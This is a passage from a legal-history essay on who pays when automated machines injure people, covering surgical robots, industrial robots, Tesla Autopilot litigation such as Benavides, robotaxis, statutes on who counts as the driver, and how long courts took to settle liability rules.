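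*Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017) was about warnings. In 2008 Fred Taylor had the same operation at a hospital in Bremerton, Washington. It was his surgeon's first da Vinci operation without a more experienced surgeon supervising. Intuitive had advised surgeons to avoid very overweight patients in their early cases, and Taylor was very overweight. After several hours the surgeon switched from the robot to open surgery. Taylor suffered a torn rectum and other serious complications, and died about four years later.

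A jury cleared Intuitive, which had relied on its warnings to the surgeon. Under the "learned intermediary" doctrine, the maker of a drug or medical device generally need not warn patients directly if it warns their doctor, who can judge the risk for them. The Washington Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the jury should have heard that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital. The doctrine covers warnings to patients, but the hospital had bought the robot and decided which surgeons could use it, and it needed to know the dangers to set sensible requirements for them. In *Goldsmith*, the case about the unguarded cockpit button, the airline crew's expertise had helped to protect the maker, but in *Taylor* warning an expert surgeon did not satisfy the maker's duty to the hospital.

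### A machine without discretion

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, has written two studies of how American judges think about robots. *Robots in American Law* (Calo 2016) draws on hundreds of cases from more than half a century and examines nine closely, covering tax, import duties and shipwrecks as well as injuries. Often the robot made no difference to the law. *What the Past of Robotics Law Says About Its Future* gives the example of a cameraman hurt by a robotic lawnmower on the set of a Stephen King film about murderous machines, whose injury raised essentially the same legal question as one caused by a falling stage light.

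In other cases the judge's idea of a robot mattered. In 1987 a Maryland court had to decide whether the singing mechanical animals at Chuck E. Cheese restaurants gave a "performance", which would have made the food taxable. It held that they did not, because a pre-programmed machine has no skill and cannot make spontaneous mistakes. The court thought the animals were most like an elaborate jukebox. In a 1989 dispute over a shipwreck, a federal court accepted that a salvage team could take possession of the wreck with a remotely controlled submarine, because it regarded the submarine as an extension of the team.

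For *Robots as Legal Metaphors*, Calo searched a legal database for "robot" in headnotes, the short summaries that editors attach to decisions, and set aside every case that involved a real robot. In the remaining cases, judges had used the word about people. They insisted that they were not robots themselves, distrusted witnesses who testified robotically, and excused people who had acted as someone else's robot. The judges almost always used the word to mean a person with no discretion. The method is limited because lawyers, not judges, write the headnotes, and a figure of speech is only indirect evidence of how a judge would decide a case about a real injury.

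*Frye v. Baskin* (1950), a Missouri case, is the clearest example of how the idea affects liability. John Frye, a minor, had his father's Jeep and asked his date, Kathryn Baskin, to drive, though she did not know how. He gave her directions, and she crashed trying to obey when he told her to turn one way and then the other. His father sued her for the damage. The appeal court upheld a verdict for Baskin, reasoning that she had controlled the car as "a robot or an automaton" would, so any negligence was John's.

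Calo suspects that a judge of that time would not have described a young man that way, and thinks the court could simply have found both of them careless. But the reasoning closely matches that of the industrial cases. If a robot does only what someone told it to, a court can look instead to the person who gave the instructions or wrote the program.

That picture was fairly accurate for the robots that hurt Payne, Jones and Holbrook. In those cases the unpredictable behaviour came mostly from people, who climbed walls, skipped lockout or put in a gate with no interlock. It fits newer machines badly. Calo calls their behaviour "emergent" rather than "autonomous", because "autonomous" suggests an intention that the machine does not have. By "emergent" he means that a system solves or creates a problem in a way its programmers did not foresee. Amazon's warehouse robots, for instance, rearrange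 stock according to what customers buy together, so a children's book may end up beside the toothpaste without anyone needing to know where either is.

Tort law normally makes people pay only for kinds of harm they could have foreseen. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting near a Washington mink farm frightened the mothers into eating their young. Blasting carries strict liability, but the company did not have to pay because this was not the kind of harm that makes blasting dangerous. Calo imagines a car programmed to experiment with fuel efficiency that starts its own engine in a closed garage and kills its owner with carbon monoxide. A court might struggle to hold anyone responsible for a death so unlike an ordinary car accident.

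The mink case may be a weaker guide than Calo suggests. A company that lets a car experiment can foresee that some experiments will be dangerous, even if it cannot predict which ones. The victim could have more trouble with proof. Helen Payne lost partly because she could not show that a programming error had moved the robot, and a machine that has learned its behaviour may have no such error.

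## Driver-assist and driverless cars: careless driver or defective product, 1969 to 2026

The robots that killed Payne and Holbrook operated inside fences, and compensation law kept their families from suing the employer. Cars share the road with strangers, who can sue both the driver and the manufacturer if they are injured, so each has a reason to blame the other. A driver-assist system steers, brakes or keeps speed, but the driver must still supervise it, so a crash that involves one usually also involves a driver who was not supervising. Courts have had to decide whether the driver's carelessness was the only cause.

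### Cruise control and the speeding ticket

The first drivers to blame the automation were trying to escape speeding convictions. In *State v. Packin* (1969), a New Jersey motorist said his cruise control had malfunctioned. The appeal court held that someone who entrusts a car to an automatic device is still "driving" it and is just as responsible if the device fails. The judges reasoned that a motorist could otherwise avoid the traffic laws by giving part of the driving to a machine.

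In *State v. Baker* (1977), a driver charged with doing 77 miles an hour in a 55 zone in Kansas said his cruise control had stuck while accelerating. He had tried the off button, the coast button and a tap on the brake before he got it to disengage. He pointed out that courts elsewhere had excused a driver whose brakes failed without warning and another whose throttle stuck. The Kansas court upheld his conviction, reasoning that brakes and a throttle are essential to a car, whereas he had chosen to give up some of his control by using cruise control.

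The reasoning resembles Grier's in *Derby*, where a master who entrusted his carriage to a coachman was liable for the coachman's disobedience. But these cases involved traffic offences that required no proof of carelessness, and neither court had to consider whether the device's maker should pay for an injury. The Kansas distinction also looks weaker now that manufacturers sell automatic braking and lane-keeping as safety equipment.

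### Prosecuting the person in the seat

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to sit behind the wheel, watch the road and take over if necessary, had a television show streaming on her phone.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and it did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled Volvo's emergency braking while its own software was driving, and had programmed a one-second delay before hard braking to avoid reacting to false alarms. The board named Vasquez's inattention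 as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing one.

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, and an Arizona prosecutor said in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in 2023, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation. The outcome is close to Elish's "moral crumple zone", at least for criminal blame. Uber paid the family, although no court ruled on what it owed.

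On 29 December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla exited a freeway in Gardena, California, ran a red light at 74 miles an hour and hit a Honda, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. The car was on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assist system, which keeps the car in its lane and at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Prosecutors charged Aziz Riad with vehicular manslaughter, in what was probably the first American felony case against a driver using a widely sold driver-assist system. They did not mention Autopilot in the charging documents. He pleaded no contest and received two years' probation. As in *Packin*, the prosecutors treated the person in the driver's seat as the driver.

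### Drivers and passengers against Tesla

Civil juries at first took much the same view. Justine Hsu sued Tesla for negligence, fraud and breach of contract after her Model S veered into the median of a Los Angeles street in 2019 and injured her face. In April 2023 a jury found Tesla not at fault. *Driver who claimed Tesla's Autopilot caused a crash* (Nayak and Schneider, 2023) describes the trial as probably the first of its kind. Tesla's manual had told owners not to use Autopilot on city streets.

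The first trial over a death came that autumn. Micah Lee's Model 3 left a highway near Los Angeles in 2019, hit a tree and caught fire. The crash killed Lee and badly injured his two passengers, one of them an eight-year-old boy. The plaintiffs asked for $400 million plus punitive damages. Tesla answered that Lee had been drinking and that it was unclear whether Autopilot was on (Carrier Management, 2023). Its lawyers called the crash "classic human error", according to Transport Topics' *Tesla Wins First Jury Trial Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*. The jury found no manufacturing defect.

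The jurors took until their fourth day to reach this verdict, and they split nine to three, the minimum majority for a verdict in a California civil trial. *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, a Marquette University Law School blog post, nonetheless treats it as an easy verdict against a driver who had been drinking. The plaintiffs also included passengers, who were blameless but still had to prove that a fault in the system made the car swerve. They had trouble proving that the system was on.

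The next major case ended without a ruling. Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died in 2018 when his Tesla hit a concrete barrier on a California highway. Autopilot was on, and a game was running on his phone. Tesla settled with his family in April 2024, just before trial, for an undisclosed sum.

A Florida appeals court ruled in a case over a death involving Autopilot, but only on punitive damages. Jin and Levine report that Stephen Banner died north of Miami in 2019 when his Model 3 drove under the trailer of a truck that had turned onto the road, shearing off the car's roof. In November 2023 the trial judge, Reid Scott, found "reasonable evidence" that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, and other managers knew that Autopilot was defective, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Finds Evidence That Tesla, Musk Knew About Autopilot Defect* (2023). He allowed the plaintiff to ask for punitive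 damages.

The appeal court reversed the trial judge in *Tesla, Inc. v. Banner* (2025). Florida permits punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of misconduct or of negligence bad enough to compare with manslaughter. The judges thought the evidence showed that Autopilot was "state-of-the-art" and met all industry and regulatory standards. They also said it was still largely true that Florida courts had "all but eliminated" punitive damages in car-defect cases. Injured people could still claim ordinary compensation.

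### The stop sign on Card Sound Road

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S about 100 miles home from his office in Boca Raton to Key Largo while on the phone to an airline. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Autopilot limited its own speed to 45 miles an hour on Card Sound Road, which had two lanes and almost no lighting. McGee pressed the accelerator and went up to 62, which overrode the speed control but left the steering on, and then he dropped the phone and reached down for it.

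The car detected a stop sign, the line painted at the junction, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. It did not sound an alarm or brake. About 1.65 seconds before the impact, Autopilot shut off with a visual alert but no explanation. The car ran through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

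McGee told the emergency operator that he had not been looking. He settled with the Benavides family and Angulo for an undisclosed sum, and the plaintiffs went to trial against Tesla in Miami in July 2025. Judge Beth Bloom had already dismissed their claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation, as Fortune (2025) reports. Their claims of defective design and inadequate warning remained, as did their request for punitive damages.

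The plaintiffs argued that the design was defective because it lacked three features:

- Geofencing would have used the car's location to keep Autopilot off roads it could not handle. The owner's manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, yet the car let McGee switch it on anyway.
- A camera could have checked that the driver was watching the road. Tesla instead relied on sensing hands on the steering wheel, and some owners fooled it by wedging an orange or a water bottle in the wheel. After repeated warnings the car imposed a "strikeout", which turned Autopilot off, but the driver could restore it by shifting into park and back into drive.
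- The automatic braking responded only to hazards in the car's own lane. The Tahoe was off the road on the far side of the junction.

The strikeouts were probably the plaintiffs' best evidence. McGee had 23 in the three months he owned the car. He had one of them on the last drive and was one chime away from another. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

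### What the driver believed

The plaintiffs had a harder time proving that any of these features would have prevented the crash. Their experts agreed that keeping Autopilot off that road would not have stopped McGee from accelerating. Mary Cummings, an engineering professor, conceded that she could only speculate about whether he would have used his phone in a car without Autopilot. Drivers without such a system had run the same stop sign. The plaintiffs' argument therefore depended on expert testimony that Autopilot had made McGee complacent, and that he would probably have paid more attention if the car had required him to.

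McGee's evidence supported both sides. He knew that the car did not drive itself and that stopping at signs was his job, but he also expected it to brake for a parked car. He testified that he had "trusted the technology too much" (quoted in Condon, 2025, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*).

The marketing evidence was meant to explain that trust. In a partly staged video, Tesla had told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and that the car was driving itself. Musk said in a 2017 talk that within about two years owners would be able to sleep while their cars drove. But there was no evidence that McGee had seen the video or heard the talk, and he did not think Musk's statements had affected his decision to buy. He had probably watched other videos online or on Tesla's website, including one of people driving with their hands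 off the wheel.

The name "Autopilot" also mattered because Florida uses the consumer-expectations test for design defects, alongside the risk-utility test, and a product's name helps form an ordinary buyer's expectations. An aircraft autopilot cannot see traffic either, and aviation's pilot-in-command rule is based on the assumption that a human is watching. Only to someone who knows how pilots work, therefore, was the name more accurate than Tesla's critics allow.

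Tesla replied that no car in the world in 2019 could have prevented the crash. It made its fullest case in its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025), arguing that the experts had never identified a 2019 car with all three features, that tests of that year's most advanced cars showed none could have avoided a crash at McGee's speed, and that the car met or exceeded industry standards. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which commands the car to go. Tesla also relied on its warnings, including an on-screen message each time a driver switched on the automatic steering, and argued that nobody needs a warning that driving without looking is dangerous.

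Bloom rejected the argument that McGee had to be the only cause. Under Florida law an injury can have several legal causes, and a cause need not be the main one, so she held that a jury could find that both McGee and Tesla had contributed substantially to the crash. In *Goldsmith*, the case about the unguarded cockpit button, by contrast, later mistakes by others, including a professional crew, excused the maker. McGee was an ordinary owner with no training, and Tesla knew from its own records that he kept looking away.

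In August 2025 the jury put 67 percent of the responsibility on McGee, the driver, and 33 percent on Tesla. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains why it mattered that the victims were not driving the Tesla. Most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers, and in most states a plaintiff who bears most of the fault collects nothing. With 67 percent of the fault, McGee would usually have recovered nothing for his own injuries. Benavides and Angulo had done nothing wrong, so McGee's fault reduced what Tesla owed them but did not defeat their claim.

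### How $129 million became $243 million

According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, the jury valued the pain and suffering of Benavides's parents at $59 million. It valued Angulo's loss at $70 million, more than the $54 million his lawyers had asked for. Tesla had to pay only its share of those sums, plus all of the punitive damages.

| | Benavides family | Angulo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss as the jury valued it | $59.00m | $70.00m | $129.00m |
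| Tesla's 33 percent | $19.47m | $23.10m | $42.57m |
| Punitive damages, shared between them | | | $200.00m |
| Tesla owes | | | $242.57m |

McGee's 67 percent came to $86.43 million. Tesla does not have to cover it, so the plaintiffs have only whatever McGee agreed to pay.

Punitive damages make up more than four-fifths of the judgment. Tesla argued that *Banner* ruled them out altogether, and that Florida law in any case limited them to three times the compensation Tesla itself owed, or $127.71 million, for a total of $170.28 million. It also argued that the US Constitution limited them to the same amount as that compensation, for a total of $85.14 million. Before trial, Tesla had refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million. If the jury's compensation figures stand, Tesla will pay less than that only if nearly all the punitive damages are removed.

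Tesla also objected that the jury had heard too much about Musk, other crashes and missing data. The plaintiffs had recovered crash data that Tesla had failed to produce. Tesla called the failure a mistake, and its motion noted that Bloom had found no bad faith. But according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations over the data.

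### The appeal

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. She ruled that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama (No. 26-10858).

Several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla on 9 July 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, writing with insurers and other business groups, mainly complains in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that the jury punished Tesla for offering one safety feature without adding others. The groups argue that buyers in 2019 did not expect geofencing or driver cameras because few cars had them. They add that cars designed to brake for objects outside their lane would stop for hazards that do not exist and might be hit from behind. They predict that large verdicts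 will act as an "innovation tax".

The objection about braking is sound, because a design change that prevents one kind of crash can cause another, and the risk-utility test is supposed to account for that. The objection does not apply to a longer lockout after a strikeout, which one of the plaintiffs' experts thought would have prevented the crash. The argument from industry custom is weaker, because if no carmaker monitors drivers well, the whole industry has the same problem.

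The brief from Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group, addresses only the punitive damages. It argues that such damages are wrong where a manufacturer met industry standards, took steps to reduce the risk, or was less to blame than someone else, and that all three apply to Tesla. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the whole judgment, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla also relies on a pre-trial agreement that Tesla says imposes the same limit.

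The punitive award looks more vulnerable than the finding that a bystander can recover from the maker despite a careless driver. *Banner* concerned the same system, the same state's law and similar evidence, but it did not address the ordinary Florida rules about causation on which the bystander finding rests. Even a full victory for the plaintiffs would have limited force as precedent, because Florida's courts need not follow a federal court's reading of Florida law.

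The state legislature also considered a bill that might have helped Tesla. Senate Bill 1616 would have limited the liability of companies that make such systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee on 13 March 2026, but its sponsor can file it again.

### Settlements since the verdict

Tesla won the case over Lee's death in 2023. Lambert (2026) overlooks that win in *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*, writing that Tesla lost badly the one time it did not settle a fatal case before trial. Tesla has settled several important cases in 2026. In one of them, a car using Full Self-Driving, a more advanced driver-assist system, had killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2023, according to Chen (2026) in *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*. That crash prompted a federal defect investigation,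 according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026).

In September Tesla settled with the family of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez. He died in February 2023 when his Model S, on Autopilot at about 70 miles an hour, hit a fire truck parked across a California interstate at the scene of an earlier accident. His brother, a passenger, suffered serious injuries.

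The Mendoza case could have tested fraud, a better claim for drivers because a driver's inattention looks less like his own fault when deception helps to explain it. Mendoza's family accused Tesla of fraud as well as defective design, saying he had trusted Autopilot because of what Tesla and Musk said about it. In May 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria let the fraud claim go ahead. He found the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading" and held that Musk's statement that the system was "probably better" than a human driver could support the claim. The case settled, so no jury will decide whether Mendoza was deceived.

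In Katy, Texas, a Model 3 crashed into a 76-year-old woman's home and killed her. The victim was again someone outside the car. Her family sued both Tesla and the driver, as Stan (2026) reports in *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*. The driver said the car was on Autopilot, but federal investigators found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. McGee had pressed the accelerator no more than a fifth of the way, which left Autopilot partly on, so Tesla's argument that the driver was the sole cause is stronger in Texas.

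### A car accused of careless driving

In December 2017 a Chevrolet Bolt belonging to Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, was changing lanes in San Francisco with a backup driver in the driver's seat. It returned to its original lane and collided with a motorcyclist, Oscar Nilsson, who was passing. He sued General Motors the following month.

Nilsson's lawyers pleaded only negligence, although lawyers would normally have alleged a defect in the software. They attributed the negligence to the car itself, alleging that General Motors had breached its duty of care because its vehicle "drove in such a negligent manner" that it veered into the next lane. General Motors admitted in its reply that the Bolt had to use reasonable care in driving, but denied that the Bolt had failed to do so and blamed Nilsson for moving over too soon.

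This way of pleading has a large practical advantage for an injured person. In *Benavides* the plaintiffs needed experts to propose a better design and show that it would have prevented the crash. Nilsson could have asked a jury, as in any case against a driver, whether a careful driver would have made the same move. The claim resembles vicarious liability, with the car in the employee's place. But *Nilsson v. General Motors* settled in 2018 before any judge decided whether a car can be negligent.

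### Who the law calls the driver

Legislatures have gone further than the courts, mainly because traffic codes are full of duties that only a "driver" or "operator" can have. In 2016 the federal car safety regulator told Google that it would treat the software as the driver of Google's planned car without a steering wheel, for the purpose of federal vehicle standards. Several states passed laws with a similar effect:

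| Law | Driver or operator while the system is engaged | Where the rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2016 | The automated driving system | Compliance with traffic laws |
| Texas, 2017 | The owner of the automated driving system | Compliance with traffic laws only |
| Tennessee, 2017 | The system, if the person using it follows the maker's instructions | Traffic laws and the car owner's liability for injuries |
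| Florida, 2019 | The automated driving system | The state's traffic code |

Calling software the operator mostly establishes that the human passenger was not driving. It does not by itself give an injured person anyone to sue, because software has no money and cannot be a defendant. Michigan addressed this problem for certain automated ride services by requiring the carmakers that run them to assume liability for every crash in which the system is at fault. Someone must still decide when the system is at fault, and the legislature did not say whether to judge it as a driver or as a product.

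In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless car run by Waymo, Google's sister company, after it made an illegal U-turn. They could not write a ticket because there was no driver to name on it. A California law that took effect in July 2026 lets police send the company a notice of the violation instead.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides the driver's responsibilities among several parties. A company, usually the maker or developer, must take responsibility for how an authorised car drives itself. The person in the seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who is immune from prosecution for how the car drives while the system is on. The user must still handle matters such as insurance, and must take over when the car signals, provided it gives enough time. If nobody in the car could take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. To be authorised, a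 car must drive at least as safely as careful and competent human drivers.

The Act also makes it an offence to market a vehicle in terms likely to mislead people into thinking it can drive itself. American plaintiffs have had to bring that complaint as claims of fraud and defective design. The government plans to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

An earlier Act, passed in 2018, governs compensation in Britain. If an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The victim must prove that the car caused the accident, but not that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. This rule is much closer to the Massachusetts statute that made railroads pay for fires than to the two design tests in *Benavides*, and it keeps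 the victim out of disputes between driver and manufacturer over who was at fault.

### Robotaxis and the people outside them

Robotaxis, driverless cars that carry paying passengers, have no driver to share the blame, but other people can still contribute to an accident. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, and fled. The robotaxi braked but hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

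A careful human driver would presumably have stayed put or got out to look, so the dragging would have been the easiest part of the accident to blame on Cruise, whether a court judged the car's driving or its design. No court had to decide, because Cruise reportedly settled with her for between $8 million and $12 million. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and in 2024 the company admitted giving federal regulators a false report that left out the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service that December.

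Jenifer Hanki's suit against Waymo concerns a duty that a human taxi driver would have had at the kerb. She alleges that in February 2025 a Waymo stopped illegally beside a San Francisco bicycle lane and a passenger opened a door into her path. She hit the door and was thrown into a second Waymo, also blocking the lane. Waymo advertised a feature that warned passengers about approaching cyclists, but she says it gave no warning. Her claims, which include negligence, cover both where the car stopped and the failure to warn its passengers.

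Waymo can answer that the passenger opened the door. The cases about elevators without attendants could help either side. A Waymo passenger does little more than choose a destination, and the court in *Haag* did not treat a rider who pressed a button as running the machine. But opening a door into traffic is the passenger's own act, and in *Ross* the rider's own mistake helped defeat her claim.

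## How long each machine took to get a settled rule

Cars that steer themselves under a driver's supervision have led to injury claims for less than ten years, and courts have not agreed on who should pay. Four dates show roughly how long courts took to settle the rule for older machines, which helps in judging whether this is slow.

The count starts with the earliest traceable injury that led to a complaint or a claim, though people were injured before that without claiming. An engine ran over and killed the politician William Huskisson at the opening of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway in 1830, but the passenger claim counted here arose from the 1841 crash near Haywards Heath. Complaints about fires go back further. Wilde found two letters from 1832 in which Marshall Fowler complained to the directors of the Stockton and Darlington Railway about fire damage to his plantation. For workers,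 the count starts with Nicholas Farwell's crushed hand, which Friedman dates to 1837 in *Work Accidents*.

The second date is the first reported appellate ruling. For fires, the U.S. Supreme Court's *St. Louis and San Francisco Railway Company v. Mathews* sets out the English rulings, including *Aldridge* in 1841. For workers, Gagliardo's *Development of Common and Employer's Liability Law in Kansas* (1941) begins the American cases with a South Carolina ruling from 1841, the year before Farwell lost his appeal. For cars, a National Academies Press report on driverless vehicles identifies *Mason v. West* as the first published decision in an injury suit. A New York court decided the case in 1900, and an appeal court reversed the decision in 1901. A longer search might turn up an older claim, so the first two dates could be too late but not too early.

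The third date is the year the rule was settled. In England, where one appeal court could bind the others, that is the year of the ruling that decided the question. In the United States, it is the year by which appellate courts had applied the law of at least three states to the same question and most had given the same answer. Three is an arbitrary minimum, but with fewer rulings "most courts" means very little. The fourth date is the year a legislature replaced or fixed the rule nationally.

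The workers' row also relies on *The Burdens of All* (Ranney, 2021), a history of how American law came to spread the cost of accidents. The figures in parentheses are years since the first injury.

| Machine and claim | First injury | First appeal | Settled rule | National statute | Sources of the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway passengers, England | 1841 | 1844 (3) | 1869 (28) | None | *Copyhold Cutting Train Crash*; rulings in *Carpue* and *Readhead* |
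| Railway fires, England | 1832 | 1841 (9) | 1860 (28) | 1905 (73) | Wilde for 1832 and 1905; U.S. Supreme Court for the rulings |
| Railway workers, US | 1837 | 1841 (4) | 1854 (17) | 1908 (71) | Friedman for 1837; Gagliardo for 1841; Ranney for 1854 and 1908 |
| Elevator riders, US | 1878 | 1889 (11) | 1918 (40) | None | Rulings in *Treadwell* and *Monaghan* |
| Cars, against driver or owner, US | 1900 | 1901 (1) | 1907 (7) | None | National Academies Press for 1900 and 1901; ruling in *Lewis v. Amorous* |
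| Autopilots, US | 1947 | 1968 (21) | Not settled | None | Rulings in *Brouse* and *Nelson* |
| Industrial robots, against the maker, US | 1979 | 1987 (8) | 2006 (27) | None | Guinness World Records; rulings in *Williams* and *Jones* |
| Driver-assist systems that steer, US | 2018 | 2025 (7) | Not settled | None | The suit over Walter Huang's death; ruling in *Banner* |

### How firm the end dates are

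After the *Readhead* appeal in 1869, only New York still held railway companies to guaranteeing passengers a sound train. Liability for fires was still disputed in 1853, when Baron Martin held in Liverpool that anyone whose locomotives threw sparks was liable like an insurer. The *Vaughan* appeal settled the dispute in 1860 by making railways liable only if they had been careless, and the U.S. Supreme Court cites four later English decisions in line with it. But that rule covered only engines on rails. In *Powell v Fall* (1880), a man who ran a steam engine on a public road had to pay for a fire although he had not been careless, because the Acts that regulated road engines had preserved his neighbours' right to sue.

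For elevators, the end date is that of the Iowa case in which the majority and the dissenters both accepted that the owner owed a carrier's care. The dissent cited decisions from seven other states. Using 1901, when an Illinois judge called the rule "well settled", would cut the interval from 40 years to 23. New York never adopted the rule. For cars, courts in Georgia, Iowa and New York had refused by 1907 to hold people liable merely for owning the car that did the harm. The rule on claims against car makers took much longer to settle, since Massachusetts kept the privity barrier until 1946.

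The date for robots is the least well supported. It rests on appeals under Michigan, Arkansas and New York law, and in all of them the courts treated the robot as ordinary machinery. Workers' claims against their employers needed no new rule because, as Gifford notes, 43 states had adopted workers' compensation laws between 1911 and 1921.

The few reported autopilot appeals concern different questions, such as the airline's maintenance or the maker's duty to train pilots, so there is no majority view among them. *Banner*, the only driver-assist appeal in the table, did not decide any question about ordinary compensation.

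### The workers' rule under a stricter test

Ranney's examples of rulings on the fellow-servant rule up to 1854 come from ten states. Eight had adopted the rule for free workers, Ohio had refused it, and Indiana had limited it to workers in the same department. Because eight of ten is a clear majority, the table counts the rule as settled by 1854, after 17 years.

Courts disagreed about whom the fellow-servant rule covered. Several Southern courts refused to apply it to enslaved workers whose owners had hired them out, which protected the owners' property but did nothing for the injured workers. Other courts asked whether the careless colleague was the victim's superior. Gagliardo describes how the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that distinction in *Ross*, backed away from it, and expressly rejected it in 1899. The Kansas court had relied on *Ross* a year earlier.

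| Test | Year | Years after Farwell's injury |
|---|---|---|
| Most courts that had ruled accepted the fellow-servant rule | 1854 | 17 |
| Courts also agreed on which colleagues it covered | 1899 at the earliest | 62 |
| Every state accepted it at the same time | Never | |

Even 1899 is too early a date for a settled rule, because in 1912 a lower court still had to ask the Supreme Court whether a man in a repair yard and the crew who shunted a car into him were fellow servants. The third test fails because Iowa's legislature abolished the fellow-servant rule for railways in 1862, nine years before the Kansas court adopted it.

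The starting date also depends on which case counts as the first. Lawyers usually trace the English rule to the butcher's van case of 1837. Stein (2003), in *Priestley v. Fowler (1837) and the Emerging Tort*, reads that case as a failed attempt to establish that masters owed their servants a duty of care, and traces the rule instead to *Hutchinson v. York*, the case of the railwayman killed in a collision. On that reading, the first English ruling came in 1850.

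### What the law reports leave out

Shaw, who decided Farwell's appeal, thought the lack of earlier suits of this kind was an argument against the action, "though certainly not a decisive one" (*Nicholas Farwell vs. The Boston and Worcester Rail Road Corporation*). But according to *Historical Development of Workmens Compensation* (2021), neither the early cases on a master's liability for his servants nor the reasons behind them excluded claims by a worker hurt by a colleague.

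Workers had practical reasons for not suing. Plaintiffs were barred from testifying, while the company's employees often could, and Gifford reports that 31 states repealed this rule between 1848 and the 1880s. Until about the middle of the century, courts also mostly treated it as unlawful for lawyers to take a share of the winnings as their fee, and few injured people could pay them any other way. Gifford cites research showing that the large rise in injury claims began one or two decades after railways and streetcars became the main ways to travel. So the early railway intervals partly reflect how long it took before ordinary people could sue. Cars arrived after those obstacles were gone, in cities full of injury lawyers, which probably helps explain why they took only seven years to get a settled rule.

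Other claims were settled privately and never reached the law reports. George Stephenson, the locomotive builder, told a House of Lords committee in 1836 that sparks had set fire to a farmhouse and several other buildings beside the Leicester and Swannington Railway the previous summer. As a director and shareholder, he had to pay part of the damages, as Wilde recounts. That was about six years before the first reported ruling on a railway fire. Most injured workers' claims against employers also ended in private settlements. After compensation boards replaced the courts, they were soon receiving more than 350,000 claims a year, according to Gifford's figure for 1917.

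Even now, few car accidents lead to reported court decisions. American police recorded about 5.6 million crashes in 2012, according to the National Academies Press report, and only a small percentage led to lawsuits. High-volume law firms known as "settlement mills" resolve many of the claims. Having few decisions matters less for cars, where the rule is already clear, than for a new machine.

Reported appeals are not a fair sample. Gagliardo concludes that someone apparently brought the 1871 Kansas case that adopted the fellow-servant rule just to get the rule established. Dow, a brakeman injured while coupling freight cars, blamed the conductor but carefully avoided alleging that the railroad had been careless in employing that conductor. The railroad's lawyers filed an elaborate brief, and the court decided for the company in a very short opinion. Appeals are also a poor guide to who was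 getting hurt. In Ranney's survey of five state supreme courts between 1870 and 1920, about a third of the railroad cases concerned animals that had wandered onto the track.

The lack of a settled rule for driver-assist systems is weak evidence that they are unusually hard for courts, because the claims are only eight years old. Only cars had a settled rule that early. Of the six rules that settled, the middle two took 27 or 28 years.

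### Customers, insurers and regulators

Courts took longer to settle the rules for customers than for workers or people hurt by cars, even though the business had already accepted some responsibility for its customers. The rules took 28 years for railway passengers and 40 for elevator riders, compared with 17 for workers and seven for people hurt by cars. Railway passengers had the presumption of negligence by 1844, and courts spent the remaining years on a marginal problem, flaws in the metal that nobody could have found. For elevators, the long dispute was about whether a rider counted as a carrier's customer.

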